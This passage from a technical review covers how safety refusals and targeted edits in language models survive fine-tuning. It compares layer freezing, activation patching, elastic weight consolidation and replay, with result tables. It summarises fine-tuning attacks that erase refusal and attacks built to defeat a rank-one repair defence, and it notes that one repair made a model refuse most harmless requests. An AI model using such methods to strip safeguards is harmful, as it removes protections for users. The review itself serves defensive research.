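Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for whole layers instead. They put each question in a fixed template, so that the last token was always the same, and recorded the vector at that token after each layer. They then measured the angle between the vectors for two harmless questions, and the angle between the vectors for a harmless and a harmful one. The two angles were about the same in the first few layers, but somewhere in the middle of the network the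 second became larger. The pretrained versions of three of the models showed no such gap, so Li and colleagues attribute it to safety training.

To find the exact boundaries, they multiplied the weights in a candidate range of layers by a number close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refused. Llama 2 normally refused 169. It refused 297 when they scaled layers 6 to 14 by 1.15, but only 189 when they also scaled layer 5. They took layers 6 to 14 as Llama 2's "safety layers", and found similar blocks of five to seven layers in Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3.

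### Scattered weights

Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model then complied with.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
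| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

The paper concludes that freezing worked only with 10 training examples and more than half of the neurons frozen. Even then, the model complied with almost a quarter of the requests. The paper describes the percentages frozen as shares of the safety-critical neurons, but they look like shares of the whole model, because each is 96.1% of a round number and the matrices inside Llama 2's layers hold 96.1% of its weights. If so, freezing two thirds of the model did not protect its refusals from training on 100 harmless examples.

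Wei and colleagues suspect that training builds new pathways around the frozen weights. This is plausible because they froze only individual weights, so every layer still had some that could change.

### Whole layers

Li and colleagues had much more success with their safety layers. They fine-tuned all four models on three kinds of data that contained nothing harmful. The first was a set of 1,000 ordinary instructions. In the second, every answer began with "Sure, the answer is:", which trains the model to open with agreement. The third mixed ordinary examples with ones in which a trigger phrase in the instruction was paired with the same opening.

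The harmful rate is the share of 520 harmful requests that a model answered. With every layer free to change, it rose by an average of 25.5 percentage points after training on the ordinary data, 58.0 on the agreeable answers and 57.9 on the triggered ones. With the safety layers frozen, it rose by 3.5, 2.8 and 4.4 points, and the models learned the new task about as well as they did with every layer free.

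The choice of layers seemed to matter. After ordinary training, Llama 3's harmful rate was 44.4% with nothing frozen and 9.6% with layers 6 to 12 frozen. Freezing only the layers before that block gave a rate of 59.4%, and freezing only the layers after it gave 37.3%. Freezing the same number of weights, chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, gave 43.7%.

In a further test, they added openly harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the resulting harmful rates in percent.

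| Harmful examples added | Llama 2, nothing frozen | Llama 2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, nothing frozen | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0 | 7.9 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 90.7 | 23.3 |
| 200 | 93.5 | 68.3 | 98.8 | 78.8 |

Freezing helped in every case, but with 200 harmful examples both models answered most harmful requests anyway.

### Measuring where refusal breaks

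In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether freezing would preserve refusal if someone knew which layers were frozen and trained the model only on harmful examples. They used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 5 to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. After training on 100 examples, all six stopped refusing almost entirely.

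They located the damage by activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one model into another. They gave the original model and the damaged one the same harmful request. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's vectors with the original's for every token of the request and each new token of the answer. The damaged model's later layers then finished the computation. If it refused, the changes in those later layers were not enough by themselves to break refusal.

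In Llama 3.1 8B, patching at layer 12 restored refusals on at most 5% of requests. Patching at layer 15 restored them on 77% to 91%, close to the original model's 92% to 96%. Lee and colleagues define the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching restores at least half as many refusals as patching at the last layer. It was layer 15 in all three training runs.

Copying in activity from another model might also have made the damaged model refuse, whatever that activity represented. To check this, the researchers copied in the original model's activity on a harmless request instead. The damaged model then refused at most 10% of the time, whichever layer they copied.

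They also found that a simple classifier, trained on the original model's activity, could usually still rank harmful requests above harmless ones in the damaged model. This is weak evidence that the basis for refusal survived, because classifiers did nearly as well on three models that had never had safety training, which means that much of this ability comes from pretraining. The result on those three models also complicates Li and colleagues' finding that pretrained models show no gap, since the angle between two vectors can miss a difference that a trained classifier picks up.

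### The damage moves to other layers

Lee and colleagues then repeated the training with every layer up to the recovery depth frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, they froze layers 0 to 17, because the average recovery depth in earlier runs was 17. The next table gives the results, in percent, after 100 harmful examples. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard, a separate model trained to judge safety, rated as unsafe.

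| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before training | Refusals after, layers frozen | Unsafe after, nothing frozen | Unsafe after, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
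| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Freezing the layers that carry refusal did not preserve it in any of the six models. When Lee and colleagues patched layers 18, 21 and 24 of the newly damaged Llama model, they restored almost no refusal. The recovery depth had moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. In the other five models, the recovery depth ended up two to nine layers above the frozen block.

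The first training run also changed layers 18 to 31, but those changes alone did not stop the model from refusing, since patching at layer 15 restored refusal. With the lower layers frozen, training changed the upper layers differently, and these changes were enough to stop refusal. Across the boundaries tested in Llama, freezing reduced the total size of the weight change to as little as 0.55 times its original size, but the change in each matrix that could still train grew to as much as 1.57 times its original size. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that unfrozen weights compensate in this way when edited facts fail despite freezing. In the two-weight network, the free weight likewise makes up for the frozen one.

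The recovery depth therefore describes where one training run did its damage and doesn't rule out damage elsewhere. In Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, training only the last layer reduced refusals to 13% or less. The two OLMo models refused more often, and the larger one still refused 90% to 96% of requests after the same training. But a model with one trainable layer can probably learn little else, and Lee and colleagues did not test how well these models learned a useful task.

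The unsafe rates are more encouraging, as they fell in all six models. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had much less effect. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a standard list, such as "I cannot". With the layers frozen, Llama Guard rated 30% of answers safe even though they contained no such phrase, up from 7%. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked to teach cyberbullying, the Llama model repeated the request as a question, answered no and recommended kindness. Freezing preserved some of the models' caution, but most answers were still unsafe in five of the six models.

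### How much harmful data freezing can withstand

Freezing worked when there was little harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with layers 0 to 17 frozen, compared with at most 5% with no layers frozen. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. This limit varied by model: at 25 examples, with their layers frozen, OLMo 2 7B still refused at least 95% of harmful requests, while Tulu refused 21% to 52%.

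A company is more likely to have a few harmful examples mixed into a useful dataset. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 100 training examples, 5% of them harmful. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the task. When 15% of the examples were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests, and at 35% it refused at most 4%.

These results explain much of why Lee and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Li and colleagues. Most of Li and colleagues' training data was harmless, while Lee and colleagues' main tests all used only harmful data. Lee and colleagues also froze the layers that Li and colleagues published, in the same four models, and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell to between 0% and 19%, and freezing these layers protected the models no better than freezing an equally wide block elsewhere.

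Lee and colleagues describe the earlier tests by Li and colleagues as using only backdoor or ordinary instruction data. Those tests also included mixtures with harmful examples, and on these the two papers largely agree. In both, freezing gave useful protection when about 5% of the data was harmful, but most of that protection was gone by 15% or 20%. Li and colleagues also assumed that a company offering fine-tuning would first filter out openly harmful examples, so they did not intend their method to work alone against a dataset full of them.

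It is less clear whether the number of harmful examples matters or their share of the training data. Li and colleagues' frozen models withstood 50 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, whereas Lee and colleagues' Llama model failed after training on 25 harmful examples alone. This suggests that the share matters, but the two groups used different models and learning rates. Lee and colleagues also tested a mixture with 5% harmful examples, but that was only five examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of number from that of share.

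Harmful data can't explain Wei and colleagues' failure either, since they trained only on Alpaca. But their training did far more damage than Li and colleagues' did. Without freezing, their Llama 2 model complied with 94% of harmful requests after 100 harmless examples, while Li and colleagues' copy of the same model answered 10.6% after 1,000. The two groups scored answers differently, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Some of Li and colleagues' success may come from gentler training. Still, freezing whole layers helped in Li and colleagues' experiments, while freezing scattered weights did not.

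### Harmless data and the last layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined how training on harmless data weakens refusal. When they trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals brought the share down to zero, but training on the same 100 examples afterward raised it to 59.6%.

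To see what had changed, they used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the vector from an earlier layer. This shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. In the damaged model, refusal words such as "sorry" still gained strength through the middle and late layers. But words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended up stronger, so the late layers no longer favoured refusal.

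Other results fit this account. Ten examples of refusal brought the share of unsafe answers back to zero. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut it from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. But an apology is such a strong hint that this result is weaker evidence of what the model had kept.

Guo and colleagues also patched activity from the safety-trained model into the damaged one. Patching at the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones, but such a high figure is almost guaranteed because hardly any computation remains after that layer. Patching at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it means the later layers could still turn a healthy vector into compliance. However, Guo and colleagues replaced the vector at only one token, so later layers could still use damaged vectors from the other tokens. Lee and colleagues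 replaced the vectors at every token, which may partly explain why they found recovery at a much shallower layer.

Openly harmful training may weaken the refusal signal itself. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that the logit lens showed refusal words in the later layers of the original Llama 3.1 8B, but mainly agreement and computer code after harmful fine-tuning. Across five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 52–92% to 3–7%.

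The dot product from the first training step explains only part of the damage from harmless data. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of harmful training, a rough proxy for how strongly each example opposes refusal. Even after training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples, Llama gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

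Li and colleagues found that freezing every layer after Llama 3's safety layers only lowered the harmful rate after ordinary training from 44.4% to 37.3%. Freezing the middle layers worked much better, even though the last ones could still change. Guo and colleagues' account, in which harmless training breaks refusal in the last layers, doesn't predict this. But they used a slightly newer model and didn't test freezing, so it isn't clear whether the two results conflict.

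### Why a location is not yet a defence

A developer who finds where a network computes a behaviour may still be unable to protect it there. Patching can correctly identify the layers that one training run damaged, but the next run can damage different ones. Lee and colleagues point to a similar result for facts. Causal tracing, which uses the same kind of restoration test that guided ROME, often locates a fact in a layer that is not the best one to edit.

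They found the same weakness in a defence that repairs the model after training. The defender subtracts the original weights from the new ones, splits the difference into rank-one pieces and removes the two largest. On four models, this brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% after short training runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate at first, but only 35% after longer training that also changed more of the matrices. It recovered none of the original refusal rate when the attacker had prepared for the repair.

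Lee and colleagues derive five checks from these failures for any defence based on where a behaviour is located in a network. The first is to test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. The second is to report the range in which it holds, since testing Llama with only five or only 100 harmful examples could have made freezing look either excellent or useless.

They also recommend testing with harmless requests. One of their repairs made Qwen2.5 14B refuse 98% of harmful requests, almost as many as the original model, but also 66% of plainly harmless ones.

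The fourth check is to compare the method with a simpler change of the same size. Lee and colleagues tried limiting the weight change to directions associated with safety training, which restored at least 92% of refusals against the two attacks designed to get around the rank-one repair. Shrinking the whole change by the same amount worked equally well, so the choice of directions added nothing against those two attacks, though it did help against ordinary ones.

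Finally, the defender needs a way to tell when the defence has failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector for failures of the rank-one repair and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tuning runs. It caught three of 14 failures. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tuning runs, whose weight changes looked the same as those from harmless training by the detector's measure.

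## Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a softer alternative to freezing, which fixes some weights completely and leaves the rest free. EWC lets every weight change but adds a penalty to the loss when it does, with larger penalties for weights that mattered more to the old behaviour. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC for networks that learn one task after another. Most of the evidence still comes from that setting, and the closest test on an edited language model used a simpler penalty than EWC's.

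### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Suppose a network learns first from dataset A and then from dataset B. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything the network learned from A. It is the posterior from training on A, which serves as the prior for training on B.

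Nobody can compute that term exactly for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, the weights at the end of the first round. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic with its peak at the centre, so only its curvature is missing. The full curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store, so they keep one number per weight and ignore the pairs. Finding the most probable weights then means minimising

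L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities react to a small change in that weight:

F_i = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)².

For each possible answer y, this squares the slope of the answer's log-probability and weights the result by the answer's probability. Near a minimum of the loss, it equals the second derivative, which is the curvature required for the Gaussian, but computing it takes only first derivatives.

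In principle, the derivation also determines λ. If L_B is an average over examples, λ is roughly the number of examples in A divided by the number in B. In practice, the Gaussian is a crude approximation, and people tune λ by trial and error.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the weights, θ*, when the old training ends.
2. Run examples of the old behaviour through the network, compute the squared slopes and average them to get each F_i.
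3. Train on the new data, adding λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i) to the gradient of each weight at every step.
4. Test both the old behaviour and the new task, and adjust λ if either is poor.

This requires storing two extra numbers per weight, or about 3 billion for GPT-2 XL.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, making each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. Ordinary training on a second task made the network forget the first. A network trained with EWC learned three tasks in a row and remained good at all of them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, with a maximum score of 1 per game for human-level play. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned several games. In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues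 (2025) confirmed on scrambled and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

### Other ways to rate importance

Several methods use the same quadratic penalty with something else in place of F_i.

| Method | Importance of a weight | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| L2 anchoring | The same for every weight | Only the old weights |
| EWC | Average squared slope of the log-probabilities | Examples of the old behaviour |
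| Synaptic intelligence | How much the weight contributed to lowering the loss during the old training | A record kept during that training |
| Memory aware synapses | How strongly the size of the network's output reacts to the weight | Inputs, but no correct answers |

L2 anchoring resembles weight decay, but pulls weights towards their old values instead of zero. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit experiment, it protected the first task fairly well, but it penalised changes to every weight equally and left little capacity for learning the second.

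Synaptic intelligence doesn't suit an edit like ROME's because it adds up each weight's contribution over many training steps, and ROME computes its change to the matrix from a formula in one step. Memory aware synapses fits better. According to *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017), the method works on any trained network and any chosen set of inputs, so a developer could run it on prompts about the edited fact. Its weakness is that it uses logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that an answer with a very negative logit gets strong protection even though its probability is close to zero and it doesn't need preserving.

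### Anchoring at the edited weights

To protect an edit, the developer has to change the method in two ways. The anchor θ* must be the weights after the edit, because a penalty anchored at the original weights would pull the weights back toward their values before the edit. The developer should also compute the importances on prompts that test the edit, such as different ways of asking where the Space Needle is, because importances computed on general text would mostly protect general ability.

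The penalty has an advantage over freezing the edited layer because these importances cover the whole network, so weights in earlier and later layers that affect the probability of "Paris" also get some protection.

If the developer later makes a second edit, the anchor has to move again. EWC can keep a separate penalty for each task, but a penalty anchored before the second edit would work against that edit. Memory aware synapses, as *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) describes it, avoids this problem by keeping a single anchor and updating it after every task.

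A robotics experiment suggests that the choice of prompts used to measure importance matters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Act on What You See*, trained a navigation model with 7 billion weights to give people more room than objects of the same size in the same place. It then did so in 96% of test pairs, up from 53%. Next they trained it to slow down before likely collisions. Without protection, the first behaviour fell to 74%. An EWC penalty with importances computed on ordinary safe scenes kept it at 87%. When they also froze some middle layers, it was 84%. Adding a second EWC penalty, with importances computed on the person-and-object pairs that tested the behaviour they wanted to keep, raised it to 93%. The last figure reflects all three protections together, and the behaviour came from training rather than from an edit. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*,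 found that EWC anchored at the safety-trained weights helped preserve refusals, but that replaying stored safety examples worked better.

### A compromise between the edit and the new data

A single weight shows how much protection the penalty gives. An edit has set the weight to 0.5, and the new data would be fitted best by a value of 1, with loss ½(w − 1)². With the penalty, training minimises

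½(w − 1)² + (λF/2)(w − 0.5)².

Setting the slope to zero gives w = (1 + 0.5λF)/(1 + λF). The weight settles at 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, when λF = 1, and at 0.55 when λF = 9. Even a large penalty leaves some drift, and keeping the weight within 0.01 of its edited value requires λF = 49. Raising λ indefinitely isn't a good substitute for freezing the weight, because at a fixed learning rate plain gradient descent starts to overshoot and eventually diverges.

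This is a case of conflicting fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning is easier to withstand. If unrelated data gives the loss a small constant slope g with respect to the weight, the penalty stops the weight at a distance of g/(λF) from its edited value. Without the penalty, the weight would keep drifting as long as the slope persisted.

### Why a confident edit gets less protection

Suppose the network is choosing between two answers, "Paris" and "Seattle". The edit's score S is then the log-odds of "Paris", and if p is the probability of "Paris", the Fisher information works out as

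F_i = p(1 − p) · (∂S/∂θ_i)².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 when p is 60% and 0.0099 when p is 99%. For the same slope, an edit held at 99% confidence gets about 1/24 of the protection of one held at 60%. In the one-weight example, this would reduce a λF of 9 to 0.37, and the weight would settle at 0.86 instead of 0.55. This matters because successful edits are often held at very high confidence, as Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile edit was.

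Part of this is reasonable, because S has to drop further to flip the answer of a confident edit. It has to drop by 4.6 if p starts at 99%, but only by 0.4 if p starts at 60%. If one weight causes the whole drop, the penalty at the flipping point is still higher for the confident edit (0.105λ) than for the uncertain one (0.020λ). But the quadratic badly underestimates the damage to the confident edit. The exact divergence between the old and new probabilities at that point is 0.64, six times the estimate of 0.105. For the uncertain edit, the estimate is almost exact.

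Many implementations make the problem worse by using only the slope of the correct answer, a shortcut known as the empirical Fisher. The factor then becomes (1 − p)², which is 0.16 at 60% and 0.0001 at 99%, a ratio of 1,600. With this version, the penalty for flipping the confident edit is about 12 times smaller than for flipping the uncertain one, when it should be larger.

A similar failure occurred in a model that predicts how batteries age. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that importances computed after training had converged gave a penalty about 10,000 times smaller than the loss on the data, too small to have any effect. The remedy was to compute them at the tenth epoch, while the gradients were still sizeable.

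The shortcut also gives too much influence to examples that the network gets wrong. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) trained a small classifier on data with 5% of the labels flipped. The mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance. Something similar could happen to an edit that works on nineteen paraphrases and fails on the twentieth. Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 10% on the failed prompt and 99% on the others. If the slopes are equal, the failed prompt counts 8,100 times as much as each of the others, so the penalty would mostly protect weights that matter for the failed prompt.

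### Computing the Fisher information properly

The original EWC paper didn't explain how to compute F, and researchers have since done it in several ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of them on an image dataset split into five tasks of two classes each. The accuracies are for the best λ found for each version.

| How F was computed | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
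|---|---|---|
| Exactly, on all the old data | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exactly, on 500 old examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One answer per example, sampled from the model | 83.8 | 817 |
| Correct answer only (empirical Fisher) | 83.3 | 817 |
| Correct answer only, averaged over batches before squaring | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

The exact versions were slightly better, and using only 500 examples barely reduced performance. The batch version is common because it is convenient in PyTorch, but it lets gradients that point in opposite directions cancel before they are squared. On a simpler digit benchmark, all five versions scored about 99%, but the batch version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so copying λ from another paper is risky.

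An exact calculation over every possible token would take a lot of compute for a language model. An edit would need much less, since a few hundred prompts would probably be enough and only a handful of answers matter. A general option that takes less compute is to reuse the running average of squared gradients that AdamW already keeps, the v in its update rule. *Fishers for Free* (2025) reports that this works as a measure of importance in EWC. But that average reflects the data the model was last trained on, so it would be of little use for an edit computed from a formula.

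Two papers from 2026 try to remove the dependence on confidence. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every logit while computing the importances. With two possible answers, this replaces (1 − p)² with p², so an edit at 99% confidence gets more protection than one at 60%. They tested the method on image classifiers that first learned 50 classes and then five batches of ten more, without access to old images. Final accuracy on all 100 classes of an ImageNet subset was 11.4% with EWC, 9.2% with synaptic intelligence, 21.1% with memory aware synapses and 66.2% with reversed logits. When the classes arrived in twenty equal batches, reversing the logits gave only 17.2%.

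Some of that gap may come from a weak version of EWC. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, a software library that van de Ven says uses the batch shortcut.

Wiest instead divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output. With two possible answers, this cancels p and leaves only the squared slope of S, up to a constant. A small constant added to the divisor prevents division by zero, but it also means that examples the network fits almost perfectly still lose their influence. In a test on artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, with λ chosen on separate data, accuracy was 2.0 percentage points higher than with EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On a sequence of language tasks, the change made little difference.

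Wiest also tried reversed logits on a pretrained image model, where they did slightly worse than ordinary EWC on the ImageNet renderings (56.9% against 59.8%) but much better on an image segmentation task. The severity of the saturation problem therefore seems to vary a lot between settings. For an edit, the simplest fix would be to use (∂S/∂θ_i)² directly as the importance, since the developer already knows which answer the edit should produce. No published work has tested this on edited facts.

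### An edit for secure code

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of a penalty on an actual edit. Sun and colleagues used an existing method, UltraEdit, to make language models write code with fewer security holes. The edit changed weights in the second-to-last layer, using 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. It made some models worse at programming in general, so Sun and colleagues then trained each model for two epochs on ordinary coding exercises. They call the combination SafeEdit.

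All the weights could change during this training, but the loss included the penalty

μ‖θ_edit − θᵉ_edit‖²,

where θ_edit stands for the weights that UltraEdit had changed and θᵉ_edit for their values just after the edit. This is L2 anchoring restricted to the edited weights, with no Fisher information. Sun and colleagues set μ to 0.001.

They measured security as the share of generated programs in which CodeQL, an automatic code checker, found no relevant vulnerability. Its results matched manual inspection in 37 of 40 cases. They measured correctness as how often a program passed the tests on 164 standard problems. The table gives both as percentages, for programs sampled with a medium level of randomness.

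| Model | Secure, original | Secure, edited | Secure, after training | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Correct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 71.3 | 76.7 | 73.2 | 43.6 | 32.4 | 57.5 |
| CodeGen 6B | 65.4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 18.1 | 8.6 | 24.6 |
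| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 79.5 | 80.3 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 75.0 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 69.7 |

The training lowered security by an average of 0.3 points and raised correctness by an average of 13.7 across these six models and two others. Sun and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents the training from overwriting the edit.

The results for individual models make that less certain. Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 of the 9.5 points it had gained from the edit. Three other models became more secure than they had been right after the edit, and a penalty that only preserves the edit can't explain that. Training on the coding exercises probably improved security by itself. On 17 types of vulnerability that the edit hadn't covered, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 49.3% originally, 48.8% after the edit and 54.8% after the training. The edit hadn't raised the average, so the gain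 must have come from the training.

Sun and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is the same training with μ = 0. The nearest comparison is with a penalty ten times weaker, on two models:

| Model and sampling randomness | Secure, μ = 0.001 | Secure, μ = 0.0001 | Correct, μ = 0.001 | Correct, μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, low | 70.6 | 67.5 | 45.7 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medium | 69.7 | 66.2 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
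| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, low | 85.3 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, medium | 85.8 | 80.5 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

The stronger penalty raised security by 3 to 5 points in all four comparisons without reducing correctness. With the weaker penalty, Llama was slightly less secure than the original, unedited model. These results are decent evidence that the penalty helps, but the security test had only 24 prompts, and for Llama even the stronger penalty preserved little of the edit. Sun and colleagues didn't try a larger μ or importances based on Fisher information.

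### Damage that the penalty misses

Keeping one importance per weight doesn't account for how changes to different weights combine. In the small network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, suppose again that w₁ has been edited to 0.5 and w₂ is 1. At x = 1, the output's slope is 1 with respect to w₁ and 0.5 with respect to w₂. For squared-error loss, the importances are the squares of these slopes, 1 and 0.25. If training raises w₁ by 0.1 and lowers w₂ by 0.2, the output barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.48. If training raises both weights by those amounts, the penalty is the same but the output rises to 0.72.

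The error grows with the number of weights. If n equally important weights all shift slightly in the direction that hurts the edit, their effects on the score add up, and a penalty that included interactions between pairs of weights would be n times larger than EWC's. Conflicting fine-tuning produces this kind of coordinated shift because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that lowers the new loss. The difference is visible even with two weights. When λ is 9, the output settles at 0.55 if only w₁ can move, and at 0.60 if w₂ can also move, with its own penalty.

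Changes to weights rated as unimportant can do more harm, as they can with freezing. SafeEdit's penalty covers only the edited weights, so in the small network w₂ could rise to 2 and cancel the edit without being penalised. EWC gives w₂ some protection, but it measures importance only once, using the weights as they are just after the edit. If a neuron outputs zero on every test prompt, its weights have slopes of zero and get no protection. Later training can switch the neuron on, and it may then push the answer back towards "Seattle". Wiest points out that a single average importance per weight can hide a weight that matters a great deal to a few inputs, and that it goes out of date as the network changes. Recomputing the importances now and then would help, if the trainer still has the prompts.

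With LoRA, the trainer has to apply the penalty to the entries of the added product BA, since W itself never changes.

The more a new task relies on the protected weights, the more the penalty hinders learning it. In their digit experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that two similar tasks used similar weights throughout the network. Very different tasks overlapped less in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output. A penalty strong enough to protect an edit will therefore tend to interfere most with training on closely related material, which is also the material most likely to conflict with the edit. Experiments have found only small reductions in new learning, but mostly at a moderate λ.

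Like freezing, the penalty works only if the trainer cooperates, because someone who wants to remove the edit can set λ to zero. The developer could publish the anchor weights and importances with the model, which would help cooperative trainers who don't have the test prompts.

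## Replaying the edit, holding activations and projecting gradients

EWC protects an edited behaviour indirectly, by penalising changes to the weights. Other methods focus on what the network computes. The trainer can keep showing the network examples of the edited behaviour, penalise changes in its outputs or internal activity, or remove the part of each update that would disturb the edit. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from experiments on refusal rather than on edits.

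### Replay

Replay mixes examples of the edited behaviour into the later training data. The loss becomes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λL_edit(θ),

where L_edit is the ordinary loss on stored examples, such as various questions that the edited model should answer with "Paris". Replay can repair damage anywhere in the network, because gradient descent on L_edit can use any weight that is free to change.

The earlier two-weight example shows how large λ has to be. The edit's score S had slopes (2, 1) and the new loss had slopes (1, −1), so a training step lowered the score. Suppose the replay term is −λS. The combined gradient is then (1 − 2λ, −1 − λ), and its dot product with (2, 1) is 1 − 5λ. At λ = 0.2 the score does not change, and at higher values it rises. In a real network this threshold changes from step to step, but the trainer usually picks one λ for the whole run.

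A trainer who has no examples of the edit can't replay it, but can leave out the new examples most likely to damage it. Bach and colleagues dropped the examples with the largest gradients. Many of these examples were questions with short answers, whereas the model usually gave long ones. After training on four tasks in turn this way, Qwen3 4B answered 6.0% of harmful requests, compared with 11.8% when they selected examples at random and 16.6% when they used every example.

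### Matching the edited model's outputs

Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. To protect an edit, the trainer can keep a frozen copy of the edited model and train the new version to imitate it. Learning without forgetting (LwF) does this on the new training data. In the form that Alssum and colleagues used, the loss is

L_new(θ) + β‖h_θ(x) − h_edit(x)‖²,

where x is a new training example, h_θ(x) is the vector that leaves the last layer and h_edit(x) is the same vector in the frozen copy. LwF needs no stored examples, but this is also its weakness. If the new data never mentions the Space Needle, nothing in the loss directly concerns the edited answer.

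Dark experience replay (DER) makes the comparison on stored examples of the old behaviour:

L_new(θ) + λ‖f_θ(x) − z‖².

Here x is a stored prompt, f_θ(x) gives the model's current logits and z the logits that the edited model produced.

Storing logits should help with confident edits. Suppose the network is choosing between "Paris" and "Seattle", and training has lowered the log-odds of "Paris" from 4.6 to 2.6. The probability has only fallen from 99% to 93%, so the ordinary replay loss has a slope of just 0.07, compared with 4 for the squared error in the log-odds. DER therefore starts correcting the change as soon as the log-odds move, while ordinary replay makes strong corrections only when the edit is close to failing.

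### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) also stores examples, but uses them only as a check. At each step, the trainer computes the gradient g on the new data and the gradient g_edit on the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, the step would raise the loss on the stored examples, so the trainer replaces g with

g′ = g − (g·g_edit / ‖g_edit‖²) g_edit.

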